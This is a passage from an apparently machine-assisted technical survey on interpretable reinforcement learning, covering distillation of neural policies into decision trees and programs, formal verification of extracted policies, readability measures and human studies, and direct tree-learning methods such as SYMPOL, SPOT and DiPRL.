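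Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom. The state is five numbers, for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that earned the maximum score in testing, as the network had. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball.

They needed to check only one round of play, because if every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen gets back there within 40 steps, the same holds for every later round. They wrote formulas for how the ball and paddle move at each step in every case. They then used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to search for a starting state from which the ball does not return.

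Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the states responsible, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Each check took just under five seconds.

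The tree failed despite its perfect test score, but the original network didn't fail this way when it played from the same state. The researchers had no way of knowing whether the network failed in other states.

Bastani and colleagues proved less about cart-pole. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to verify that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps, from a small set of starting states, and with simplified equations of motion. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, which means that the pole and cart settle at the target position. Both the tree and the network had perfect scores, which require only that the pole doesn't fall, but neither was stable. They had to extract a new tree from a classical controller designed to be stable, instead of from the network. They then proved that this tree is stable near the target, using an approximation of the real equations.

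### Robustness, for trees and for networks

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the game, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They instead checked its robustness, which is how far every feature of a state can change before the action might change. This is simple to calculate for a tree because it is the distance from the state to the nearest leaf with a different action.

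For example, the decision tree for the grid with one muddy cell outputs "right" at x = 7, y = 7. The leaf for going up beside the mud requires x above 8 and y above 9, and the other leaf for going up requires x above 18. The action therefore stays the same as long as neither coordinate changes by more than 2.

For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. The larger tree that plain DAgger needed for a perfect score took 36 to 40 seconds. The researchers also checked a network at the same five states with Reluplex, then a leading program for verifying networks. Four checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. The network's results were also less precise, to within 0.1 instead of the tree's 0.00001. The researchers had trained this network separately on the seven numbers that the tree uses, and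 it wasn't the tree's teacher.

Those timings date from 2018, and programs for verifying networks have improved since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard set of 186 checks on small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition, scales well on networks for tasks such as cart-pole and lunar lander. The gap in robustness checks has therefore probably narrowed a lot for small control networks.

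Larger networks can still be slow to check. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks on image classifiers, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

Robustness concerns a single decision, whereas the proof for the simplified Pong game covers entire games. Marzari and colleagues describe single-decision checks as the most mature kind for networks. Proofs about many steps are still difficult because the number of possible situations grows quickly and the approximations loosen with every step. Such proofs exist for small problems. One set of checks in the competition described by Ladner and colleagues covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and combines the policy, the environment's equations and a safety condition in a single network. Trees probably keep more of their advantage in proofs about many steps, but proofs about trees also require a model of the environment.

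### A proof covers only the policy it describes

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this approach to teams of simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other short messages and try to capture three targets. Each drone has its own network, and the researchers extracted a decision tree from each network.

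For five drones, the trees matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. Trees that used only the raw observations reached 78.2%. Much of the match therefore depended on features the researchers designed, such as the number of drones within communication range. The trees are far too large to read as a whole, with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Farooq and Iqbal suggest auditing the drones' behaviour by extracting only the parts that lead to decisions near a collision, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

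The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events, and checked it against 18 requirements. The model met 16, including all five for safety. For example, the computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The model failed a requirement for at least a 50% chance of capturing all the targets in time, and another about dividing up roles.

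These results are less certain than the Pong proof. Modelling all the drones together would take too many states, so the researchers checked collisions for two drones at a time and added up the probabilities. In each check, they estimated the other drones' behaviour from recordings. They don't claim the resulting probabilities are guaranteed upper limits.

The step from the trees to the networks is weaker still. If the policies disagree in 2.1% of states and an episode lasts 200 steps, Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound on the networks' collision probability is

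0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information. The researchers therefore ran the networks directly for 10,000 episodes. The networks had a collision in 0.2% of those episodes, and the three safety results reported for both the trees and the networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The probability of capturing every target differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. About 68% of the disagreements between the two policies occurred in crowded areas, but only 7% occurred where another drone was close enough to risk a collision, which may explain why safety matched better.

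Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the safety properties they verified for the trees transfer to the networks. Their evidence about the networks is 10,000 test episodes, which they could have run without extracting any trees. The episodes show that collisions are rare from the starting positions tested, but they don't prove that the networks have the verified properties.

A proof about the trees applies directly if an engineer deploys them, and how closely they match the networks then no longer matters for safety. The proof doesn't cover the running system if the engineer deploys the networks and keeps the trees only as an explanation. In the simplified Pong game, for example, the tree failed from a state that the network handled. The repaired tree provably never misses, but this is no evidence that the network never misses.

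Even when the tree chooses the actions, the proof may not cover the whole system. The robustness result for Atari Pong guarantees that the tree will choose the same action if its seven inputs are slightly wrong, but not if the program that extracts them from the screen loses track of the ball.

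## How is the readability of a rule set measured?

Few people could read a decision tree with thousands of nodes, even though a computer can check it. Researchers who extract rules usually want people to understand them, yet most report only a count, such as the number of leaves. The closest thing to an agreed definition of readability is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out a policy's actions by hand. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term can refer either to the computation needed for one output or to the size of the whole model.

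### One action or the whole policy

The difference matters most for deep trees. Lunar lander has eight features and four actions, and these three policies could all control it:

| Policy | Work for one action | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, ten tests deep | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves |
| Decision list, 100 rules with one condition each | 1 to 100 comparisons | 100 rules |
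| Network with two hidden layers of four neurons | 64 multiplications, plus additions | 76 numbers |

The tree takes the least work to follow for a single action but is by far the longest to read in full. Each extra level adds one comparison per action and doubles the number of leaves. An operator who wants to check one decision might prefer the tree, but an auditor looking for dangerous rules would have to read all of it.

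Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A deep tree or a long rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Counting nodes, rules and parameters

Bastani and colleagues count the nodes of a tree, which measures the size of the whole policy but not the work of tracing one action. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models on ordinary prediction tasks, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. This limits the work of tracing one output, but the tree can still have many leaves.

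The number of rules doesn't show how long they are or whether their order matters. One of the refined Mario rules has seven conditions, and anyone using it must first check that no earlier rule applies.

Parameter counts cover more of the model but depend on the counting method. For an ordinary tree, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues multiply the number of features by the number of leaves and add the depths of all the leaves. A balanced tree with three features and eight leaves has 48 parameters by this count, although 22 values (seven feature names, seven thresholds and eight actions) describe it completely.

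### Timing policies as plain code

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measures that work for every type of policy. They distilled about 40,000 policies and evaluated them without human readers:

1. Take trained networks for 16 tasks from a public collection. The tasks are eight standard control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object positions as input.
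2. Distil the networks into 15 kinds of student: linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and small networks in four sizes.
3. Translate the students into simple Python programs that perform one operation after another, without array operations or calls to a prediction library. The researchers call this unfolding.
4. Run the programs on the same processors, and record the time per action and the size in bytes.

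The time stands in for the work of finding one action, and the size for the work of reading the whole policy.

One of their unfolded policies controls the mountain car, which has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With x for position and v for velocity, it gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest:

```
left     =   0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
nothing  =  −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
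right    =  −0.763x +  8.237v + 0.054
```

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at v = 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it accelerates right. If it moves left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it accelerates left. The policy mostly pushes the car the way it is already going. A reader can calculate every action correctly without noticing this pattern.

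Before unfolding, the same policy is a single call to a prediction function, which looks identical for a formula, a tree or a network. Kohler and colleagues found that, in this form, policies of the same type had almost the same running time and size, however many parameters they contained. By these measures, a tree with four nodes would be about as readable as one with 128, which contradicts user studies. Comparisons between types can also be unfair, because a network may calculate many products at once while a program checks its rules one by one. The researchers object similarly to using verification times as evidence that trees are more readable than networks, since different software verifies each type.

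### No type of policy wins on every task

The policies rank differently on the two measures after unfolding. Trees run faster than networks, but a network can be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as one would expect from Lipton's argument.

The best compromise between return and readability also depends on the task. On lunar lander it is a small network, and on Pong it is a tree, whichever measure is used. Simplifying the lunar-lander policy lowers its return only past a certain point. On Pong, only policies above a minimum readability solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize, but the students that failed may just have been poor at imitating this particular network.

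None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 features. Some fairly readable ones solved Pong, which has 20 features, and half-cheetah, which has 17. However, half-cheetah counted as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of the return of Ringer and Tokic's network.

To find out which tasks allow readable policies, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the two measures from facts about each task. The number of state features was the most important predictor, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. Part of this link is automatic, because a linear formula needs a weight for every feature. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they are based on only 16 tasks.

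The study also compared ways of training the students. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the control problems and the robots. Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games, which gives some support to weighting states by how much the choice of action matters, although each method had only five repetitions per game. The average student matched the network well on the simple control problems but not on the robots or the Atari games.

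Running time and size in bytes are both imperfect measures of readability. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person takes longer to multiply, so the timings probably understate how much easier trees are to follow. Size in bytes penalizes helpful names, since replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program longer but easier to understand.

### Do the features mean anything?

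Lipton treats the meaning of a model's parts as a separate property, decomposability. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous features.

In *ReShap*'s Ms. Pac-Man example, a network compresses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, and a tree uses these features to choose an action. In one case, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The researchers had a language model explain this decision in plain English, but the explanation only repeats that some features were above their thresholds and others below.

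The lunar-lander example also has three comparisons. The lander fires its main engine because its vertical velocity is below −0.05, its angular velocity is below 0.02, and its vertical velocity is also below −0.1. A reader can see that the lander is falling and that the engine will slow it down. The two examples are equally readable if we only count comparisons, but only the reader of the lunar-lander example can judge whether the decision makes sense.

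Both published trees stop at a depth of three for legibility, but the reported returns come from the full trees, so the readable trees are not the policies that were tested.

### Running a written explanation

Named features make it possible to explain a policy in sentences, but fluent sentences can be wrong. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test such sentences by turning them back into rules:

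1. Record about 10,000 steps of a trained agent, and divide each feature into levels such as "low" and "high".
2. For each action, group similar states and keep the conditions that the most common ones share.
3. Put the conditions into a sentence with a fixed template.
4. Turn each condition into a rule, weighted by how often the agent took that action when the condition held. If no rule covers a state, use the nearest one.
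5. Compare the rules with the recorded decisions, then let them control the task.

The researchers also count the conditions, to measure length, and the duplicates, which are conditions that appear under more than one action. A duplicate means that the same situation leads to different actions.

For an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas, part of the answer to "When will you uptilt?" is "Interference is below Medium and SINR is between Low to Medium", where SINR is a measure of signal quality. A network engineer would know these terms but would still need the thresholds behind "low" and "medium" to predict the agent's next action.

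On the mountain car task, the rules matched about 92% of the agent's decisions with five levels per feature and got the car out of the valley in some episodes. They failed on cart-pole and lunar lander, where Terra and colleagues say a few mistakes in critical states decided the outcome.

On the antenna task, the best rules scored 10.88, compared with 11.08 for the network. They used two levels per feature and matched 70% of the network's decisions. A version with six levels matched more of the decisions (80%) but scored lower (10.10).

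This method can reveal that an explanation leaves out something important, but it can't show that people understand the explanation, because a computer applies the exact thresholds and weights correctly however long the sentence is.

### Tests with people

Researchers rarely ask people to predict a reinforcement-learning policy's actions from its rules. In the cart-pole study by Silva and colleagues, participants predicted actions faster with a tree or a decision list than with a simplified network, and they rated the tree and list easier to interpret and use. The analysis covers ratings and times but not accuracy, so it can't distinguish quick guessing from understanding.

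*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured how accurately participants could work out how a driving policy would accelerate and change lanes in three situations. They were more accurate with a tree than with a neural network, and they checked both the tree and a written paragraph faster than the network. Background about the driving situation saved them time with the network but not with the tree or the paragraph.

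People may not prefer the format that helps them most. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, had 231 people predict a policy's actions from a tree, a text or a program. Trees led to better predictions, but participants preferred the text, and their experience with computing also affected the results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) likewise reports that, for models that classify text and tables, people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them.

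Opinion surveys are weak evidence of readability. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* had 19 AI experts choose the most interpretable of four Pong policies, but told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully.

The three prediction studies used trees trained on reward, so they test the tree format rather than extraction from a separate network. *ReShap* tests an extracted tree, with 50 participants and four questions about Ms. Pac-Man, but doesn't compare it with any other type of model. The questions also don't fit the published tree, which starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, so the participants probably saw a different tree.

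None of these studies asked outside readers to find and repair a fault, which would be a harder test than predicting an action. The researchers or Claude made the successful repairs to extracted programs, such as the Pong edit.

Much of the usual evidence that people find trees readable comes from classification. The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite to support their measures include work on protein function prediction and medical data. Someone reading a classifier's output checks one answer about one case, but an operator may have to follow a policy through hundreds of steps. When the researchers added up the computing time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between return and readability stayed the same, but this again did not test human readers.

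*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), also outside reinforcement learning, fits a measure of readability directly to people's survey answers. People answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The same approach could show whether bytes and running time predict the mistakes people make with extracted policies.

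### Language models as readers

Language models are a cheaper substitute for human readers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate ORCAID's rules and ordinary trees from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, then choose the more interpretable of the two. All six chose ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly on the hopper and the half-cheetah. These ratings and choices are subjective, like the 19 experts' opinions, and the researchers say they still have to establish whether the language models agree with human judges.

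*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) measures readability with a task instead of relying on opinion. One language model describes a program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the description. The score is the similarity between the original and rebuilt programs. Obfuscated programs scored lower, as they should. But obfuscation is an extreme case, and the test doesn't show whether, of two policies written without obfuscation, the one people find easier to read would score higher.

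Language models can also take the prediction test, but they may ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would match it in 50% of cases. On several datasets, language models matched it in over 70% of cases with only the task description and class names, without any explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Adding explanations usually improved the match only slightly.

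Hiding the class names created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then only revealed those names and contained no information about how the classifier works.

The same shortcut could affect tests of policies, for people as well as for language models. Anyone who knows Pong can guess, without reading the rules, that the paddle will follow the ball. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the classifier gets wrong. For a policy, this would mean testing states where it does something unexpected, and comparing predictions made with and without the rules. The extracted Pong program that partly followed the opponent's paddle would be a good test case, because a reader could predict its mistakes only by noticing the faulty condition in the program.

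## What follows from needing a trained policy first?

Rule extraction can begin only once somebody has trained a policy worth copying. The extraction itself is cheap by comparison. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, trained networks on five standard tasks for two to four million simulator steps each, then used VIPER to extract a tree from each network with 100,000 more. Access is often the bigger obstacle, because extraction methods need up to four things:

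| What the method needs | What it is for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's action in a given state | Labelling examples | Anyone who can run the network (for plain cloning, a log of its past decisions is enough) |
| Action probabilities or Q-values | Finding ties and critical states | Usually the developer, since a finished product may output only the action |
| A simulator | Running the student, as DAgger and VIPER do | The developer, or someone with a good model of the task |
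| A readable description of the state | Conditions that people can follow | A programmer or an object detector |

An outside auditor who has only a log can clone the policy but can't use DAgger or VIPER, because both need to query the network in states that the log may not contain. Describing the states in readable terms may also take separate work, as it did for VIPER's Pong tree. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the system in such terms anyway.

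### Learning from stored decisions

In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) run the teacher for a few episodes and store each state, the action, and the teacher's Q-value for every possible action. All training then uses this fixed record, so it needs no simulator or further queries to the teacher.

Their method, EXPLAIN, starts from a lower bound on the student's return:

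J(student) − J(teacher) ≥ A − c · D², with c = γ / (2(1 − γ)³)

Here A is the teacher's average advantage for the actions the student would choose in the states the teacher visits. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the state where they differ most. Training raises A and lowers a penalty for differing from the teacher. Li and colleagues had combined advantages with a penalty in much the same way, and the bound gives a reason for doing so.

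The bound guarantees little about the finished student. With γ = 0.99, c is about 495,000, but the researchers set the penalty's weight by hand, to 0.01 in one task and 0.001 in another. D also covers every state, while training can reduce the differences only in recorded states.

The student is a set of linear formulas, one per action, not a rule list. Dispoto and colleagues first tested it on balancing a pole with 100 possible actions. They passed the action through a sine wave, so about four actions produced nearly the same force. With three to ten recorded episodes, cloning came close to the teacher's performance, and adding the advantages gave a higher and steadier return. On a mountain-car task with 50 actions, cloning alone was good enough because small errors do little harm in that task.

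The most readable result came from a simulated trading task. The teacher, an ensemble of trees, used a long list of prices, volumes and times to decide whether to buy or sell. A standard measure of feature importance suggested that it relied on most of these inputs. The student's weights showed a much simpler strategy of buying when traders want to buy more at the best price than is on offer, and selling when they want to buy less. This strategy is profitable only because the simulation has no transaction costs. The researchers don't report how often it agrees with the teacher.

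EXPLAIN still needs more detail than ordinary logs provide. They contain only the action taken, so someone with access to the teacher has to store the Q-values or find another way to estimate the advantages.

### Why train a network first?

Bastani and colleagues argue that networks are often better than trees because networks are easier to train, even when a tree could represent an equally good policy. On this view, training a network produces a good policy, and the tree only has to represent it.

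The evidence is a comparison on cart-pole between VIPER and fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy from reward. Fitted Q-iteration uses a small neural network to estimate Q-values and refits the tree at every step. After 200,000 episodes, it averaged 104.3 out of 200. VIPER's three-node tree scored the full 200, and its episode count included those spent training the network it was distilled from.

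This shows that one method from 2005 was bad at finding a tree that is known to exist. Newer methods do much better. SYMPOL, which also learns a tree from reward, reaches the maximum score of 500 on a harder version of cart-pole after one million steps, or about 30 seconds of computing.

### Faults that carry over

An accurate student also copies the teacher's flaws. Bastani and colleagues found that the cart-pole network and tree were unstable, although both had earned the full reward. That reward counts the steps for which the pole stays up, so a policy that rocks back and forth forever loses no reward. The policies also seem to have had only two actions, pushing left and pushing right, which makes it hard to come to rest.

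A closer copy of the network wouldn't have helped. The researchers replaced the network as the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller that uses a model of the cart's motion to plan 50 steps ahead. They also allowed pushes of any strength up to a limit and gave each of the new tree's two leaves a linear formula. Only one leaf applies near the target, so the stability proof had to cover only that leaf's formula. A solver took 3.9 seconds to find a region where the cart and pole settle. This region includes every state whose four numbers are all within 0.03 of the target.

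This fault came from the task's reward, so a tree trained directly on the same reward could easily have had it too. Having a separate teacher arguably made the fault easier to fix, because VIPER could copy the classical controller the same way it copied the network.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, the paper that introduced SYMPOL, describes a similar fault in a tree trained without a teacher. The agent had to walk past lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and to avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural agents failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted that by reading them. After retraining with random positions,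 the tree tested for the goal itself and solved the new layouts.

Rules extracted from a trained agent could also reproduce the mismatch between reward and goal in Seaquest. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, found that standard neural agents in this game mostly shoot enemies instead of rescuing divers. Rules extracted from such an agent would describe how to shoot well. The researchers instead had a language model write a few rules from the game's manual, such as surfacing when oxygen is low, and used them to choose between neural skills with separate rewards. Their agents rescued more divers and scored more points.

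### Return lost in copying

Copying can also lower the return, even when a good tree of the permitted size exists. On the grid without mud, suppose the teacher climbs along the diagonal, going right wherever y is at least x and up everywhere else. It always takes a shortest path. Here are two students with a single test each:

| Student | Cells where it matches the teacher | Starting cells from which it reaches the goal |
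|---|---|---|
| Right if x ≤ 9, otherwise up | 300 of 399 | 19 |
| Right if x ≤ 18, otherwise up | 228 of 399 | 399 |

The first student matches the teacher in as many cells as any tree with one test can, but it gets stuck in the top row unless it starts in the last column. The second student matches the teacher in fewer cells but reaches the goal from every starting cell. DAgger would expose the first student's failure, as with the student that got stuck beside the goal.

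*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that small VIPER trees still lose return because they use some of their few tests to imitate the teacher in states the tree never reaches. The paper's own method, OMDT, searches for the tree of a given size with the highest return. Its seven-test trees came close to the best possible policy of any size in 8 of 13 small environments.

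A distilled tree can score far below its teacher. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, VIPER trees up to six tests deep scored 164 on lunar lander, while their teachers scored 283. On DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door, the trees scored 0.55 and the teachers 0.97. The DoorKey result is hard to generalize from, because VIPER trees only five tests deep nearly matched the network on a DoorKey task in the SYMPOL paper, scoring 0.958 against 0.963. The set-ups differ, and the 0.55 is an average over only three training runs, whose results varied widely.

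### SYMPOL

SYMPOL trains an ordinary decision tree with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm for neural networks. This is difficult because a tree's tests are all-or-nothing. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the threshold.

Each node of the tree stores a score and a threshold for every feature, and tests only the feature with the highest score. It subtracts the threshold from the feature's value, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds it. If the value is 0.2 above the threshold, the squeezed result is 0.55, which rounds to 1. The agent acts on the rounded value, but the training step calculates the gradient as if the rounding hadn't happened. This method, called a straight-through operator, gives a gradient that shows which way to move the threshold. The choice of feature is trained in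 a similar way.

People therefore read the same tree that was trained, with no final conversion that could make it worse. Marton adds that gradient training, unlike CART, adjusts all the tree's tests together.

The paper compares SYMPOL with trees cloned from a trained network. These are average returns over 25 trials:

| Task | Network | Cloned tree, depth 5 | Cloned tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
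| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| DoorKey | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Empty room, random start | 0.963 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.964 |
| Gap in a lava wall | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |

SYMPOL does much better on the pendulum and the last two grid tasks, and the methods are about equal on mountain car and DoorKey. Its trees average 50.5 nodes on the control tasks, compared with 291.6 for the deeper cloned trees. But it fails on lunar lander, where it scores −57 and the network scores 241. Ringer and Tokic's extracted tree did far better on a similar task, but it was much larger.

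Using hard tests throughout makes training unstable, because a change to the top test can send most states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more data between updates as training goes on. It needs no teacher, but it does rely on a separate neural critic during training. When the critic had to share the tree's design, the cart-pole score fell from 500 to 136.

The same paper reports results for trees that are soft during training, meaning that each test mixes several features and sends a state down both branches with different weights. These trees scored 500 on cart-pole and −310 on the pendulum, but converting them into ordinary trees reduced the scores to 128 and −1,343.

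### SPOT

OMDT finds the best small tree by solving one enormous optimization problem, which can take hours. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, break the problem into a series of smaller ones:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its Q-value for every state and action.
2. Find the tree, up to a set depth, that maximizes Σₛ w(s) Q(s, tree(s)), where w(s) is the weight of state s.
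3. Calculate the Q-values of the new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree with the highest return.

Step 2 closely resembles how Li and colleagues fit a tree to a network's advantages. But the Q-values come from the previous policy in the series, so each tree is in effect the teacher of the next.

SPOT also replaces CART's test-by-test choices with an exact search called branch and bound. The search divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the value of the trees in each group by assigning every state to its best reachable leaf. It discards a group if this limit is below the value of a tree it has already found. With ten processor cores, the search solved one such problem in 16 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took over three hours.

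SPOT uses hard tests from the start, so it loses nothing to rounding. It is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if a tree of the permitted size can represent one, which is unlikely for complicated tasks. The weights should reflect how often the current policy visits each state, but Xiong and colleagues set them all to 1 in their experiments. States that the agent never reaches therefore count as much as any other, a waste that direct optimization is supposed to avoid.

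With an hour per task and trees three tests deep, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine tasks and did worse on four. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes raised the score on one task from 0.05 to 0.64, but lowered it on another from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers didn't compare SPOT with distillation, but they note that OMDT needed hours to overtake VIPER at tic-tac-toe, so a teacher can still save time.

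SPOT also needs more information about the environment than VIPER does. It requires a list of all the states and the probability of every transition, so a simulator isn't enough. The largest task had 7,958 states.

### DiPRL

DiPRL learns programs made of nested if-else statements, each of which tests a weighted sum of features. One of its cart-pole programs scores the full 500 with a single test:

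```
IF −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0 THEN left, OTHERWISE right
```

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the pole leans right by 0.1 and the other three variables are zero, the sum is −0.82 and the cart moves right, back under the pole.

During training, each test sends a state down both branches with different weights, and the policy is a weighted mixture of programs of different depths, so gradient methods can train the tests and the structure together. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains such a mixture, then keeps only the most likely depth and trains the remaining program further. If programs of depth three hold 60% of the weight and programs of depth five hold 40%, this discards the programs that hold 40% of the weight.

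DiPRL makes the mixture settle on one depth during training. It penalizes the entropy

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the weight on depth d. The discarded share can't exceed 1 − e^(−H), so it shrinks to nothing as H approaches zero. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically, because committing too early can lock in a poor program. With a fixed penalty that was too weak, the DoorKey score dropped from 0.62 to 0.13 when the researchers extracted the program.

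These are the average returns on the five tasks with a fixed set of actions:

| Task | Network | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| Mountain car | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |

DiPRL does much better than VIPER on DoorKey and lunar lander, but VIPER does better on Acrobot and mountain car. VIPER's two wins are easy to miss because the paper's table highlights only the best method that works without a teacher. Besides not needing a teacher, DiPRL can test weighted sums of features, while VIPER's trees test one feature at a time. Some of DiPRL's lead on lunar lander may therefore come from these combined tests. Weighted sums are also harder to work out by hand, and Hu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether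 people find the programs readable.

Settling on one depth doesn't prevent every drop in return, because the soft tests still have to become hard ones. On a task where a robot runs over hurdles, π-PRL had almost settled on one depth by itself, but its return fell from 250 to −849 when the program was extracted. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds and the randomness of the actions. DiPRL reached 724 on that task. In a maze, however, its final program scored 220, less than the 363 that π-PRL's soft mixture scored before extraction.

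### Can a student beat its teacher?

A student can do better than the policy it copies, unless that policy is optimal. The guarantees for DAgger and VIPER limit only how much worse the student can be. In the formula behind VIPER's loss, the student's return minus the teacher's equals the sum of the teacher's advantages for the student's actions over the student's own run. If the teacher is optimal, none of these advantages is positive, so the student can at best match it. A student of any other teacher can do better by happening to choose better actions than the teacher would.

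Extracted rules can outperform the network because they simplify its policy. Garrido-Merchán's Prolog programs smoothed over isolated mistakes of their fully trained networks before any editing. Simplification may also explain the gains of Ringer and Tokic's lunar-lander tree and of the depth-8 tree that scored 0.799 to its network's 0.760 at the gap in the lava wall. Part of such a gain can also come from removing the network's randomness. Making the network always take its most probable action would separate the two effects.

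Other gains come from further use of the reward, as with NUDGE's rule weights, Garrido-Merchán's edits and ORCAID's mirrored rules. These results show that extracted rules are a useful starting point, but the fair measure of distillation is the student's return before this further use of the reward. Even VIPER uses the reward a little in this way, because it runs all its trees and keeps the best.

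A weak teacher can make a student look impressive. On a task where a four-legged robot has to reach a random goal, Hu and colleagues' network scored 174 on average and the VIPER tree scored 329. They don't explain the gain, but the network performed poorly, ending 3.8 units from the goal on average. The tree ended 2.9 units away, and DiPRL's program 1.0. Students don't always outperform weak teachers, though. On the hurdles, the network scored −780 and its tree −1,107, and in the maze, the network scored −657 and its tree −997.

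## How do distilled rules compare with rules learned relationally?

A distilled rule set can earn a high return and still be a false description of the network it came from. Rules that an agent learns directly from reward don't have this problem, because they don't describe another policy. If they determine every action, a reader who applies them correctly can always work out what the agent will do, even if the rules are bad. This advantage is lost when the written rules are only part of the policy, which is often the case.

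### What can be unfaithful without a teacher

Many relational agents get their facts from a learned component, such as an object detector. Even if an agent uses exactly the rule "jump if an enemy is close", a reader will predict the wrong action when the detector misses the enemy. Distilled rules have the same weakness. In Boxing, detection errors lowered the score of the agent built by Grandien and colleagues more than rule extraction did. Training can also change what a predicate means, as it did with "left of ladder" in GRAIL.

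NUDGE's rules also describe a different policy without their weights. When Delfosse and colleagues set every weight to 1, the agent played Loot no better than chance. NUDGE partly makes up for this by calculating how strongly each fact affects the chosen action. In one GetOut state where the agent goes right, the influential facts include that it has no key and that the key is on its right, which a reader can match to the rule for fetching the key. But the calculation covers one state at a time, so predicting the whole policy still requires the weights.

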